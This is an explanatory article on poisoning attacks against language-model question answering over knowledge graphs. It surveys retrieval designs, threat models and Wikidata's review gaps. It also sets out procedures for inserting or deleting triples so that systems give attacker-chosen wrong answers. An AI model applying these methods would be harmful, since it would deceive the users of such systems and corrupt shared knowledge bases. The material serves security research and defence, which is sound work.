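# Knowledge poisoning of language-model question answering over knowledge graphs

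## How a language model answers questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as labelled links between named entities such as people, places, films or drugs. Language models learn many facts from their training text, but their knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, and they sometimes recall facts incorrectly. Many question-answering systems therefore look up facts in a knowledge graph and give them to the model along with the question. Fetching outside material before answering is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and fetching it from a knowledge graph is called KG-RAG.

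In a knowledge poisoning attack, the attacker leaves the language model unchanged and adds false facts to the graph, so that the system retrieves them and the model repeats them. Some large public graphs, including Wikidata, let users edit them. In *RAG Safety*, the first systematic study of poisoning against knowledge-graph retrieval-augmented generation (KG-RAG), Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this openness makes the attack easy to carry out. The damage a false fact can do depends heavily on how the system searches its graph.

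### Triples and paths

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Examples are (Cardiff, located in, Wales) and (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom). In symbols, a graph G is a set of triples (h, r, t), where h and t come from a list of entities and r from a list of relations. Order matters because swapping the head and tail can make a true triple false, as in (Wales, located in, Cardiff).

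The tail of the Cardiff triple is the head of the Wales triple, so the two join into a chain:

Cardiff → located in → Wales → contained in → United Kingdom

A reasoning path is a chain of connected triples. For example, (Cardiff, located in, Wales) and (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom) together support the conclusion that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, which neither triple states by itself. Removing the entities leaves a relation path, (located in, contained in). Many reasoning paths can fit the same relation path, such as the one from Edinburgh through Scotland to the United Kingdom.

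If someone asks which country Cardiff is in, Cardiff is the topic entity, the entity named in the question from which the search of the graph starts. Matching the word in the question to the right entry in the graph is a separate task called entity linking, which can go wrong before the search begins. The number of hops is the number of triples between the topic entity and the answer, which is two for this question.

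### Retrieve, then answer

KG-RAG systems typically work in two stages. A retriever takes the question q and the graph G and selects a small part of the graph, the retrieved subgraph G_q. A language model then receives a prompt containing q and G_q and writes the answer a:

G_q = Retriever(q, G)

a = Model(q, G_q)

The retriever is needed because graphs are too big for the model to read in full. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used pieces of graph that averaged 1,371 entities. One such piece takes about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) when written out as text, and the retriever cut this to 610 tokens.

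A system may fail to use an entity even when it is in the subgraph. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, reworded questions without changing their correct answers and tested them on a system in which a neural network searches the subgraph for candidates. On one benchmark, 74% of the retrieved subgraphs contained the correct answer, but the system answered only 0.68% of the questions correctly, because the retriever had built the subgraph around a different chain of reasoning. The same presumably holds for a wrong answer that an attacker wants to promote, which would explain why attackers try to complete whole reasoning paths.

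### Five ways to search the graph

Retrieval designs differ in whether they select paths, connected parts of the graph or single triples, and in how much of the selection they leave to a language model. Zhao and colleagues attacked four of these designs: RoG, GCR, G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG. A fifth, Think-on-Graph, is an example of the systems in which a language model explores the graph step by step.

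*Reasoning on Graphs* (RoG; Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, to plan by reading a question and writing relation paths likely to lead to the answer. The training examples were the shortest paths between topic entities and known answers. For a question about Alice's child, the plan might be (married to, father of). The system keeps the three most probable relation paths and follows each one through the graph. It starts at the topic entity and follows every triple with the first relation, then follows every triple with the second relation from each entity it reaches, and so on to the end of the path. The model then uses all the reasoning paths found to write the answer.

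RoG's matching step does not check whether a path is true or useful. For a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, it returned one path ending at Busch Stadium and another ending at Roger Dean Stadium, and the language model had to choose between them. When the model chose, an average of 74.8% of the answers to a question were correct, compared with 46.9% when Luo and colleagues skipped the model's choice and took every retrieved answer. They plan with relations because relations change less often than entities, so an old plan still retrieves the newest facts. It will also retrieve a newly added false triple if the relation matches.

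*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (GCR; Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to stop the model from inventing paths. The system collects every path of up to two hops from the topic entity and stores them in a prefix tree, which merges strings with the same beginning and shows which tokens can come next. A small fine-tuned model then writes a path one token at a time. At each step, the system sets a token's probability to zero unless the token continues a stored path, so the model can rank the options but can only write paths that exist in the graph. The small model produces ten paths, each with a suggested answer, and a larger general model reads all ten and gives the final answer.

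With this constraint, every path behind a correct answer was "faithful", meaning only that the path can be found in the graph. Without it, 48.1% were faithful on the harder of the GCR team's two benchmarks. The team defend this definition on the ground that facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified. Poisoning breaks that assumption, and a path through a false triple still counts as faithful.

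G-Retriever relies on similarity of meaning. A text encoder turns the question, each entity and each relation label into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For one of their benchmarks He and colleagues take the three entities and five links closest to the question and give each a prize, larger for closer matches. They then look for the connected subgraph S that maximises

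(sum of the prizes in S) − 0.5 × (number of links in S)

which is a version of a known optimisation problem, the prize-collecting Steiner tree. A link with no prize can still get in if it bridges two valuable pieces. On average 18 entities survive out of the 1,371.

The answering model in G-Retriever receives the retrieved subgraph both as plain text and as a vector that a second neural network computes from the graph's structure. Removing the text lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 57.0%, and removing the network instead lowered it to 54.6%. Zhao and colleagues mention only the vector when they describe the system, but in the original design any false triple that is retrieved also reaches the model as text.

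SubgraphRAG, introduced in *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), does not require the retrieved triples to be connected. A small neural network scores each triple separately, using vectors for the question, head, relation and tail, plus numbers that encode the triple's distance and direction from the topic entities. To compute these numbers, the system assigns 1 to topic entities and 0 to all others, then repeatedly replaces each entity's value with the average value of the entities that link to it. It does the same with the links reversed, and uses the values from every round. The system then lists the 100 highest-scoring triples, on average 2.3% of the candidates, in the prompt of an ordinary language model.

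Li and colleagues designed SubgraphRAG to handle graphs that change. It stores vectors for entities and relations rather than for whole triples, so the scorer can handle new combinations of known entities and relations without retraining. This helps whoever maintains the graph, but it also helps an attacker, because the scorer processes a false triple made from existing entities and relations in the same way as a genuine one.

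In Think-on-Graph, by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), the language model directs the search. Suppose a question asks for the majority party in the country where Canberra lies. The system lists all the relations attached to Canberra, and the model keeps three: capital of, country, territory. The system fetches the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps the best, at most three. The model then judges whether the paths are enough to answer the question. If they are not, another round starts from the new entities, up to a depth of three. If the paths are still not enough, the model answers from model memory, meaning what it learned in training and can state without retrieval. In the Canberra case, the graph had no "majority party" relation, but the search found (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplied Albanese's party from memory.

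Think-on-Graph searches the graph step by step and may need up to 22 model calls for one question with a width and depth of three. The GCR team measured an average of 11.6 calls and 16 seconds, against two calls and 2.6 seconds for RoG. Step-by-step search also discards candidates early. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which song by singer A won award B. At the first hop, all the singer's songs look equally relevant, so the search may discard the right one before it reaches the award. The paper's system scores a wider region first and passes information from distant entities back to nearer ones.

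Some older systems have the model translate the question into a formal database query, usually in SPARQL, and the database returns the answer. The usual complaint about these systems is that a faulty query returns nothing. For security, it matters more that the database can return an answer from a matching false triple without a model reviewing it. Current agents instead work in many small steps. *OpCredit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to issue one executable graph operation at a time (select an entity and direction, select a relation, or answer) and to read each result before choosing the next. If such an agent followed a false triple early on, it would continue searching from the wrong place in the graph.

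### The two benchmarks and their measures

Nearly all of these systems report results on WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), two sets of English questions whose answers are entities in Freebase. Freebase is a collaboratively built graph of around 88 million entities and 126 million triples. Most experiments search only a piece of Freebase, cut out in advance for each question, that contains the triples within a few hops of the topic entity. The hop and answer counts below come from the RoG study, and the piece sizes come from Zhao and colleagues.

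| | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,628 | 3,531 |
| One hop | 65.5% | 40.9% |
| Two hops | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Three or more hops | 0% | 20.8% |
| One correct answer | 51.2% | 70.6% |
| 2 to 4 correct answers | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 to 9 correct answers | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| 10 or more correct answers | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| Average triples per question's piece | 4,228 | 4,195 |

Hop counts vary between sources. Li and colleagues put 28.0% of CWQ questions at one hop, 65.9% at two and only 6.1% at three or more, so a claim about how well attacks work on "long" questions depends on which count is used. They also found that over half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and vice versa. RoG had been trained on both sets together. When they retrained it on each separately, the share of WebQSP questions with at least one correct answer fell from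 86.7% to 82.2%. Some questions have answers that are missing from the graph, so they also report results with those questions removed.

In a comparison by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o without a graph correctly answered 58.2% of questions in the WebQSP benchmark and 35.8% in the CWQ benchmark. With their retrieval system, the same model correctly answered 91.6% and 87.0%. Much of that gain depends on the retrieved triples being correct.

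Since about half of the WebQSP questions have several correct answers, one accuracy figure is not enough. Six measures are standard:

- Hit: the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the output.
- Precision: the share of the system's answers that are correct, averaged over questions.
- Recall: the share of the correct answers that the system gives, averaged in the same way.
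- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R).
- Hits@1: the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct.
- Exact match: the share of questions for which the set of answers given is exactly the set of correct answers.

These metrics respond differently to an attack. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the system normally returns both. After poisoning, it returns C, A, B, ranking the false answer C first. Hit and recall stay at 1, so neither reveals the attack. Precision falls to 2/3, F1 falls to 0.8, and Hits@1 and exact match drop to 0.

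Papers also use the names of these metrics inconsistently. Li and colleagues noticed that the papers for several systems they compared against had reported Hit scores as Hits@1. RoG's score of 85.7% on WebQSP appears as Hits@1 in *Reasoning on Graphs* and as Hit in the later GCR comparison. When Zhao and colleagues ran RoG on the clean graph and measured both, they got 85.9% for Hit and 79.6% for Hits@1. The use of "exact match" is even less consistent. Zhao and colleagues use the strict definition above, Sun and colleagues treat it as another name for Hits@1, and Kumar and Mishra count a match whenever the correct entity's identifier appears somewhere in the output.

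### What counts as poisoning

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger with the question "Which country is the movie Manchester By The Sea filmed in?" The film crew worked in Massachusetts, so the answer is the United States. An attacker then adds a single link between Manchester and England, without deleting anything or altering the model. The link completes a chain that leads to the United Kingdom, the retriever returns that chain, and the model answers "the United Kingdom." Someone skimming recent edits might well accept the link, since the better-known Manchester is in England.

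Accidental noise can produce the same kind of wrong answer as poisoning. Software that builds graphs from documents misreads sentences and confuses entities with similar names. These errors are untargeted, while a poisoner places triples where the search for a particular question is likely to go. Even true triples can do harm if they don't help answer the question. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B randomly chosen triples from the WebQSP pieces, after removing any that contained the correct answer. Its Hit score was 33.5%, compared with 51.9% when it received no triples.

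When the graph is missing a fact, the search returns nothing or an incomplete result, and the system may decline to answer or, like Think-on-Graph, fall back on the model's memory. A false triple doesn't trigger this fallback because the search finds a definite result.

Prompt injection, a better-known attack on language models, hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an order to ignore the user's question. A false triple gives no orders. It is a claim in the same format as every other fact in the graph, and a filter that looks for commands has nothing to catch. (An attacker could put a command into an entity's name, but that would be prompt injection that happens to arrive through a graph.)

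Kumar and Mishra's rewording attacks change only the question, so anyone who can submit a question can try them, whereas a poisoner needs a way to get triples into the graph.

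## Who can change the graph, and what a test should let the attacker do

A poisoning attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows what the testers let the attacker do. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. For a knowledge graph, the threat model must specify whether the attacker may insert, delete or modify triples, how many changes are allowed, and whether the attacker may create new entities. It must also specify what the attacker knows about the system and the correct answers, and what counts as success.

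Researchers attacked reasoning over graphs before language models were involved. ROAR, published by Xi and colleagues in 2023, targeted a system that answered multi-hop questions by calculating with vectors for entities and relations. According to *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the attacker looked for vectors that would push the system towards a chosen answer, then searched for real triples close to those vectors. Current attacks on KG-RAG can skip the vector calculations and insert a false fact that looks relevant to the question.

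### An attacker who can only insert

Zhao and colleagues let the attacker read the whole graph and insert triples, but not delete or modify any. Every false triple must use entities and relations already in the graph. The attacker can insert up to four triples for each of five target answers, or up to 20 per question. The attacker knows the question but not the correct answers, and cannot see the retriever, the language model, the prompts or the system's replies.

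Zhao and colleagues allow only insertion because, they say, many real graphs, such as Wikidata, require extra permissions for editing or deletion, and insertions are harder to notice. Evidence from Wikidata supports only the second reason. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) collected about 4.8 million edits that people made between September 2021 and September 2023. Unregistered users made 24% of the edits that changed existing content and 14% of those that removed content, so neither kind of edit generally needs special permission.

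Editors later reverted 11% of the insertions, 29% of the changes and 35% of the removals. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept the reverted edits but only a sample of the others, which inflates all three rates without changing their order. The lower rate for insertions could mean that people insert fewer bad facts or that reviewers miss more of them.

Another reason for banning new entities and relations is that unfamiliar ones are more likely to attract attention. On Wikidata, a new relation needs a community discussion before anyone can create it. But in other graphs, new entities are routine. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes six attacks on a 42-million-node graph of a large body of software. Five of them created new nodes, including one for an input-checking function that does not exist in the code. Programmers add functions all the time, so a new one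 presumably looks normal. The sixth created no nodes or links, and instead falsified the properties of an existing node, which kept its genuine history. A test that only allowed new links between existing entities would have excluded all six attacks.

An attacker who can't see the system can't tailor the triples to one retriever, which makes the results more general. But the attacker in these tests knew more about one of the four systems than about the others. Zhao and colleagues predicted which relations a retriever would follow by using the published planning model from RoG, one of the systems under attack. They argue that this respects the black-box rule because the attacker never interacts with the deployed system. That seems fair for the other three systems, but against RoG the attacker effectively had a copy of the component that chooses the search path. RoG's results therefore apply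 to a better-informed attacker, which is still realistic because anyone can download the model.

Withholding the correct answers from the attacker makes the attack easier to run on thousands of questions, because nobody has to look them up. It also makes the attack less reliable, since an answer proposed as wrong may turn out to be right. A real attacker who cares about one particular question can usually find the answer first, so in this respect the test probably underestimates what a real attacker can do.

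In the threat model, the attacker's formal goal is any output that leaves out the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues measure this, and also whether the system gives a target answer they chose, so that they can separate the effect of the attack from the system's ordinary mistakes. KG-RAG systems get many questions wrong even on a clean graph, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence that an attack worked, and a planted answer is much stronger evidence. But an attacker who wants to discredit a medical system may be satisfied with any wrong answer, and a test that counted only planted answers would miss some of that harm.

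Zhao and colleagues inserted the false triples into the benchmarks' ready-made pieces of Freebase, not into a live graph. Google announced in 2014 that it would shut Freebase down, so it no longer has a community of editors who could object. The triples were also placed inside the small region that the retriever would search. Because each question had its own piece, a false triple could mislead the system only on that question. In a shared graph it might affect other questions too, which would spread the damage but also make discovery more likely. The experiments therefore measure what happens once false triples are in the graph and stay there, but they don't measure how often an attacker would get that far.

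### Deleting facts instead

LoSA instead lets the attacker delete a limited number of triples, but not create entities or relations. Its target is MST5, a multilingual system that answers questions with SPARQL queries. MST5 is not a KG-RAG system, because it returns the query results to the user without passing them through a language model.

The attack has four steps:

1. Translate the question into a SPARQL query and run it to get the correct answer.
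2. Collect the triples that contain this answer and use a relation from the query. If there are too many (Pokharel and colleagues suggest a limit of 200), take a random sample.
3. Delete up to k of these triples through the database's update interface.
4. Ask the question again and check whether the answer has changed.

Pokharel and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it doesn't use MST5's internals. The attacker still needs to know the correct answer and have permission to delete from the database. The procedure takes the first k triples on the list, so a more careful choice could presumably do better.

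Deleting a fact can produce a wrong answer. If someone asks for the longest river in a country and the attacker has deleted that river's length, the query returns the second longest. Pokharel and colleagues found that most successful attacks were on questions that involve comparisons, several conditions at once or indirect relations such as family ties. They conclude that the system handles single facts well but combines them poorly. Their scoring rule may explain part of this pattern, though, because they don't count an empty answer as a success, and deleting the only fact behind a simple question leaves the query with nothing to return.

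They began with 486 questions. They dropped 216 without a valid query and answer, then 62 whose answers were not entities (dates or numbers, for example), which left 208. They edited copies of DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, from October 2016 and Wikidata from November 2020. The table gives the share of questions for which the system returned a different, non-empty answer.

| Deletions allowed per question | DBpedia | Wikidata |
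|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

Success peaked at seven deletions on both graphs. The peak is not very meaningful in itself, since on DBpedia the attack succeeded on only about five more questions out of 208 with seven deletions than with three. Success later declined because the more triples the attacker deleted, the more often the system had no answer left to give.

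If empty answers count as successes, the figures rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. Assuming these figures are for seven deletions, empty answers make up about half of the affected questions on DBpedia and four-fifths on Wikidata. They should count if the attacker wants to suppress a fact, but not if the attacker wants to deceive the user, who can see that the answer is missing. A KG-RAG system that falls back on model memory might still answer correctly after the deletion, so the 70% figure shouldn't be applied to such systems.

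Pokharel and colleagues attribute the lower success on Wikidata to its greater redundancy and more consistent relations, but they did not test this explanation. They also argue that the attack is stealthy because, with seven deletions per question, the system still had an F1 of 0.978 in their check for damage to other questions, and three measures of the graph's overall structure barely changed. The structural result is unsurprising in a graph with about 1.3 billion triples, and it doesn't show whether an editor would notice a missing fact. On the live Wikidata, people revert removals more often than any other kind of simple edit.

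In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that only an insider or a compromised component could delete triples. They study extracted graphs, which software builds from documents, and add the attacker's permissions one at a time. With Llama 3 8B, the average answer score on clean questions was 30.8. The score fell to 19.8 when the attacker could only reword the question and see how the system ranked its sources, and to 14.7 when the attacker could also access the retriever's internal calculations. Permission to delete triples from the subgraph for that question lowered it only slightly further, to 13.9.

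Rewording the question had already caused most of the damage before those deletions were added, so the small difference doesn't show that deletion is harmless by itself. The design is still worth copying because it shows how much each extra permission helps the attacker.

### How exposed Wikidata is

People can edit Wikidata without registering. It receives around ten edits per second, or roughly 860,000 a day, and human reviewers look at only a small fraction of them. The software automatically marks edits by bots, administrators and trusted editors as reviewed, or "patrolled". In *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a 2026 discussion on Wikimedia's developer task tracker, an engineer put these edits at 97.3% of the total. If both figures hold, people have about 23,000 edits a day left to check.

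The same discussion includes two samples of about 1,000 Wikidata edits each, from the recent-changes lists of the English and French Wikipedias. Across both samples, 77 edits had not passed automatically, and people had patrolled 25 of them. These numbers are small, and someone may have checked the other 52 later. An attacker who earned trusted status, or took over a trusted account, would skip this review.

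According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikidata editors agreed to semi-protect every item used on at least 500 Wikimedia pages. Semi-protection stops unregistered users and very new accounts from editing an item. A count posted in another Phabricator discussion put the number of items with indefinite semi-protection at 48,097. Wikidata now holds more than 123 million entities, so nearly all of them lack this protection.

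Protecting the topic entity also leaves much of a reasoning path open to attack, because Wikidata stores each statement on the page of its head entity. For a question about the country where a famous film was shot, an attacker could edit the page of the small town where the crew worked instead of the film's page. Wikidata has rules about what a relation should contain, for instance that a territory normally has one capital, but breaking a rule only triggers a warning. Editors have also asked for semi-protection of all relation pages, which would protect the definitions of relations but not the millions of statements that use them.

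Software helps patrollers decide where to look. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata*, reported that their classifier could cut patrolling work by 98%, but warned that it was strongly biased against anonymous and new editors, regardless of edit quality. A poisoner with an established account would benefit from that bias. The newer model by Trokhymovych and colleagues examines the content of an edit more closely. Patrollers using it would have to review 29% of edits to catch 99% of the vandalism in their test, compared with 55% using the tool then in service.

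The newer model learned from past reverts, so its training treated a plausible falsehood that nobody reverted as a good edit. People also find borderline edits hard to judge. When Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, the editor was unsure about 245. The sample covered the full range of suspicion scores, so the editor would probably be unsure about a smaller share of ordinary edits.

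Some vandalism has reached large audiences. After someone vandalised Bulgaria's entry in 2017, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito", a pop song. Another edit made thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles display "mainkra" instead of "Russia". Editors reverted the change in less than an hour, but the articles updated slowly and many readers saw it. Vandalism lasts longer where fewer people are watching. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that it survives more than twice as long in non-English text as in English. The famous cases were absurd enough for readers to spot, but a believable false triple could stay in the graph much longer without anyone recording it.

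Suppose a KG-RAG system uses a copy of Wikidata that it downloads once a week, and a false triple survives on Wikidata for one hour. If the edit is made at a random time, the chance that the copy contains the triple is 1 in 168, but if it does, the triple stays in the system for the whole week. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the edit just before the download.

### Private graphs and extracted graphs

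A company's internal graph can be poisoned even though strangers can't edit it directly. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, the tools that let AI agents query the graph shared a database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone allowed to use the tools could write to the graph as well as read it. The paper describes this arrangement as common. An outsider could also trick an authorised user into running a harmful query, or compromise the software that loads data into the graph. In cloud systems, a program on an employee's computer may be able to reuse saved login tokens.

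When a graph is extracted from text, an attacker can change it indirectly. *KEPo* (2026) considers a system that builds its graph from web pages and an attacker who can only add documents. The extraction software turns the false claims in those documents into triples. Publishing a page can thus amount to write access, although the attacker cannot guarantee that the system will collect the page and extract the intended fact.

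Zhao and colleagues expect accidental extraction errors even in graphs curated inside an organisation. These errors can help hide an attack, because a maintainer who finds a false triple may assume that the software misread a legitimate document.

### Has an attacker with write access already won?

An attacker with full control of a private database has already broken in and could replace every fact in it, so wrong answers are no surprise. That is a fair objection to tests that assume such an attacker, but it doesn't apply to Wikidata, which the public can edit, or to a graph built from web pages that anyone can publish. It applies only partly to a shared login, where an employee may have permission to write without anyone having intended it. In each of these cases, someone with a modest and often legitimate ability to add facts can influence what another organisation's system tells its users.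 For example, the wrong answer about the Bulgarian anthem reached iPhone users without anyone breaking into Apple's systems.

Write access also doesn't guarantee success. The attacker in LoSA knew the correct answer and could delete the triples around it, yet the system answered at most a third of the questions wrongly. The objection does hold for tests that let the attacker change any number of triples, because almost any system will fail under those conditions, and the result doesn't show how it would cope with a few bad facts.

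The most useful test gives the attacker the same access as the people who can change the graph. For a system built on Wikidata, this means a small number of edits from an ordinary account. The test can start with adding triples between existing entities, but it should also include changing and removing triples, since Wikidata allows both. For an internal graph with a shared login, the attacker should also be able to create new entities. For a graph extracted from documents, the attacker should have to submit documents and let the system's own software turn them into triples. Inserting the triples directly would skip this step, where many of these attacks might fail.

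## How false triples are built to complete a reasoning path

An attacker who can only insert triples cannot remove the path to the correct answer, so the false path has to reach the model alongside the true one. To build false paths, Zhao and colleagues choose wrong answers, predict the relation paths that a system is likely to follow, and add triples that connect the topic entity to the wrong answers along those paths. For comparison, they also took genuine triples about the topic entity and replaced the entity at the other end with a random one. Inserting these did little damage, even though both methods used 20 triples per question, so the choice of triples matters a great deal.

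### Choosing the wrong answers

A target answer has to be the type of thing the question asks for. If the question asks for a country, the model will probably reject a person or an event, even if the retriever returns it. Some earlier attacks on software that fills gaps in knowledge graphs used the graph's ontology (its formal scheme of categories) to replace an entity with another of the same type. Here, the attacker doesn't know the correct answer, so there is no type to copy. Zhao and colleagues instead had GPT-4 suggest plausible-sounding wrong answers and relied on it to infer the type from the question.

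The attacker may use only entities already in the graph, but GPT-4 sometimes suggests names that are not in it. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 for names in several rounds and looked up each one in the graph's list of entities, allowing small differences in spelling. They kept five target answers per question. Allowing these differences can match a name to the wrong entity when two entities have almost the same name.

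Choosing an entity of the right type also helps hide the attack. The triple (Chile, official language, Dutch) is false, but a type check would accept it because Dutch is a language.

### Predicting the relation path

Next, the attacker needs the exact relation labels that a system will look for. Freebase has about 20,000 relations, with names such as "location.country.languages_spoken". A general language model may know that Chileans speak Spanish without knowing which label Freebase uses for that fact.

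Results from GCR suggest that training a model on a graph helps a lot. Luo and colleagues tried different models as the component that writes paths, allowing each to write only paths that exist in the graph. The system found a correct answer to 38.5% of questions with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and to 87.5% with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task. These models date from 2024, and newer general models may do better without such training.

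Zhao and colleagues predicted the paths with RoG's planner, which learned from the shortest paths to known answers. If W* is the set of these relation paths for a question q, training maximises

(1 / |W*|) × Σ over w in W* of Σ over i of log P(r_i | r_1, …, r_{i−1}, q)

where r_i is the i-th relation in path w. In other words, the model learns to predict each relation from the question and the relations before it, and every shortest path counts equally.

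The shortest path to an answer does not always explain it. Li and colleagues found that RoG retrieved 71% of the shortest-path triples on WebQSP, but only 39% of the triples that GPT-4o judged relevant. This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs to predict which triples a system will retrieve, whether or not they are relevant.

### Adding the last link

Suppose the predicted relation path is (r_1, r_2, …, r_l). The attacker sets the last relation aside and follows the others through the real graph from the topic entity e_q. This leads to one or more entities, each written e_{l−1}. For each target answer, the attacker then inserts

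(e_{l−1}, r_l, target answer)

Only the last link in the path is false, so a two-hop path needs just one false triple, which attaches the target answer to the intermediate entity rather than to the topic entity named in the question. On a one-hop path, e_0 is the topic entity, and the attacker attaches the target answer directly to it.

Sometimes this method doesn't produce enough triples. The planning model reads only the question, so it can predict relations that the topic entity doesn't have. Even when the path exists, it may lead to too few entities to use up the budget of four triples per target answer. In both cases the attacker picks a random entity e′ from the graph as a bridge. For a two-hop path, the attacker inserts two triples:

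(e_q, r_1, e′) and (e′, r_2, target answer)

This fallback is clumsier because it uses half the budget for one target answer on a single path and makes a false claim about the topic entity, where an editor is more likely to look. The random bridge may also make no sense. For example, it could give a politician the nationality "Casablanca (film)", which still satisfies the rule that every entity and relation must already exist. A simple type check would probably catch many fallback triples but few of the direct ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often they needed the fallback, so it is hard to tell how much the check would have weakened their attack.

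### The Michelle Bachelet question

One of the test questions asks, in rather garbled English, which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Bachelet is a former president of Chile. The benchmark lists five correct answers: Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina. Before the attack, RoG retrieved one path and answered "Spanish Language":

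Michelle Bachelet → nationality → Chile → countries spoken in → Spanish

The last label describes the link as running from the language to the country, but the system can also follow it from the country to the language. The path doesn't include any government position, but it gives a correct answer because Bachelet held office in the country of her nationality.

The target answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. After the attack, RoG retrieved seven paths, all of which began with Bachelet's nationality:

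| Country reached | Last relation | Language | In the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | languages spoken | German | Yes |
| Chile | languages spoken | Italian | Yes |
| Chile | languages spoken | Spanish | Yes |
| Chile | official language | Portuguese | No |
| Chile | official language | French | Yes |
| Chile | official language | German | Yes |
| Chile | official language | Dutch | No |

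RoG's new answer was Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order. It still contained a correct answer, so its Hit score did not change. Precision fell from 1 to 1/4, and the top answer was now wrong.

The path through Germany appears to use the fallback method. People speak German in Germany, so the false link must be Bachelet's German nationality. A reviewer who checked only the last triple of each path would have missed the error. Germany is a surprisingly apt choice for an entity picked at random. The other false paths use the direct method, which keeps Bachelet's genuine link to Chile and falsifies only the language.

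The model left out Dutch and Portuguese although their paths had the same form as the one for French. German had two supporting paths, while French and Italian had one each, through different relations. Neither the number of paths nor the relation label explains the choice, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to an "implicit preference" of the model that needs further study.

In the example, the path RoG retrieved before the attack ended in "countries spoken in", but none of the later paths did. This change is unexplained, because RoG's planner doesn't look at the graph, so poisoning the graph shouldn't change its plans. The published lists of paths may be incomplete. The seven paths contain six different false triples, while the budget for each question is 20. If the second list is complete and the attacker used the whole budget, RoG never retrieved the other 14.

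### What it takes for each system to retrieve a false triple

A false triple has no effect unless the retriever selects it, and the conditions for that differ between systems. The following graph is an invented illustration, as are the probabilities and prizes used with it below. The question asks which currency people use in the country where Lake Orlo lies, and the graph contains six true triples:

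- (Lake Orlo, located in, Varnia)
- (Lake Orlo, fed by, River Sim)
- (Varnia, currency, crown)
- (Varnia, capital, Teska)
- (Varnia, borders, Dorland)
- (Dorland, currency, dorin)

The correct answer is the crown. The attacker wants the system to answer "dorin" and inserts (Varnia, currency, dorin).

RoG retrieves paths that match one of its three plans. If one plan is (located in, currency), RoG retrieves both the path to the crown and the path to the dorin. Both go to the answering model, so the false path doesn't have to outrank the true one. But the relation label must match exactly. If the attacker had inserted (Varnia, legal tender, dorin), which makes much the same claim, RoG would have missed it unless one of its plans used that label.

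GCR can use a false path only if the path is at most two hops long and the path-writing model ranks it among its ten best. Before the attack, the dorin is three hops from Lake Orlo, by way of Varnia and Dorland, so GCR cannot reach it. The false triple brings it within two hops. Suppose the model gives "located in" a probability of 0.9 and "currency" 0.8, and splits the last step 0.7 to 0.3 between the crown and the dorin. The true path scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and the false one 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Both would make the top ten here, but a real topic entity can have far more two-hop paths competing for those places. If the model has already learned the real currency, it will probably score the dorin lower at the last step.

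GCR can also prepare its store of paths in advance, in which case a false triple added later would have no effect until the operator rebuilt the store. Even when the false path ranks highly, the graph does not constrain the model's suggested answer, which may differ from the entity at the end of the path. In an example from Luo and colleagues, with the path constraint switched off, the model wrote a path that gave Tampa as a football player's birthplace, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama".

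To be retrieved by G-Retriever, a false triple should resemble the question. G-Retriever assigns prizes from 3 down to 1 for entities and from 5 down to 1 for links. It scores a link by its relation label alone, so the false currency link is as similar to the question as the true one. Suppose the dorin receives a prize of 1 and the false link receives 2. Each link subtracts 0.5 from a subgraph's total, so adding both to a subgraph that already contains Varnia raises its total by 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the system includes them. Without prizes, they would have lowered the total by 0.5 and been left out. The false triple must connect to the rest of the subgraph, but it doesn't need to complete a planned path from the topic entity.

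With SubgraphRAG, a false triple has to score in the top 100. The scorer uses each triple's position in the graph as well as its meaning. Lake Orlo starts with a value of 1 and everything else with 0, and each round sets an entity's value to the average of the entities that link to it. Varnia reaches 1 after the first round, and the crown reaches 1 after the second. Without the false triple, the dorin would still be at 0 after two rounds, because only Dorland links to it. The false triple adds a link from Varnia, so the dorin gets the average of Dorland's 0 and Varnia's 1, which is 0.5.

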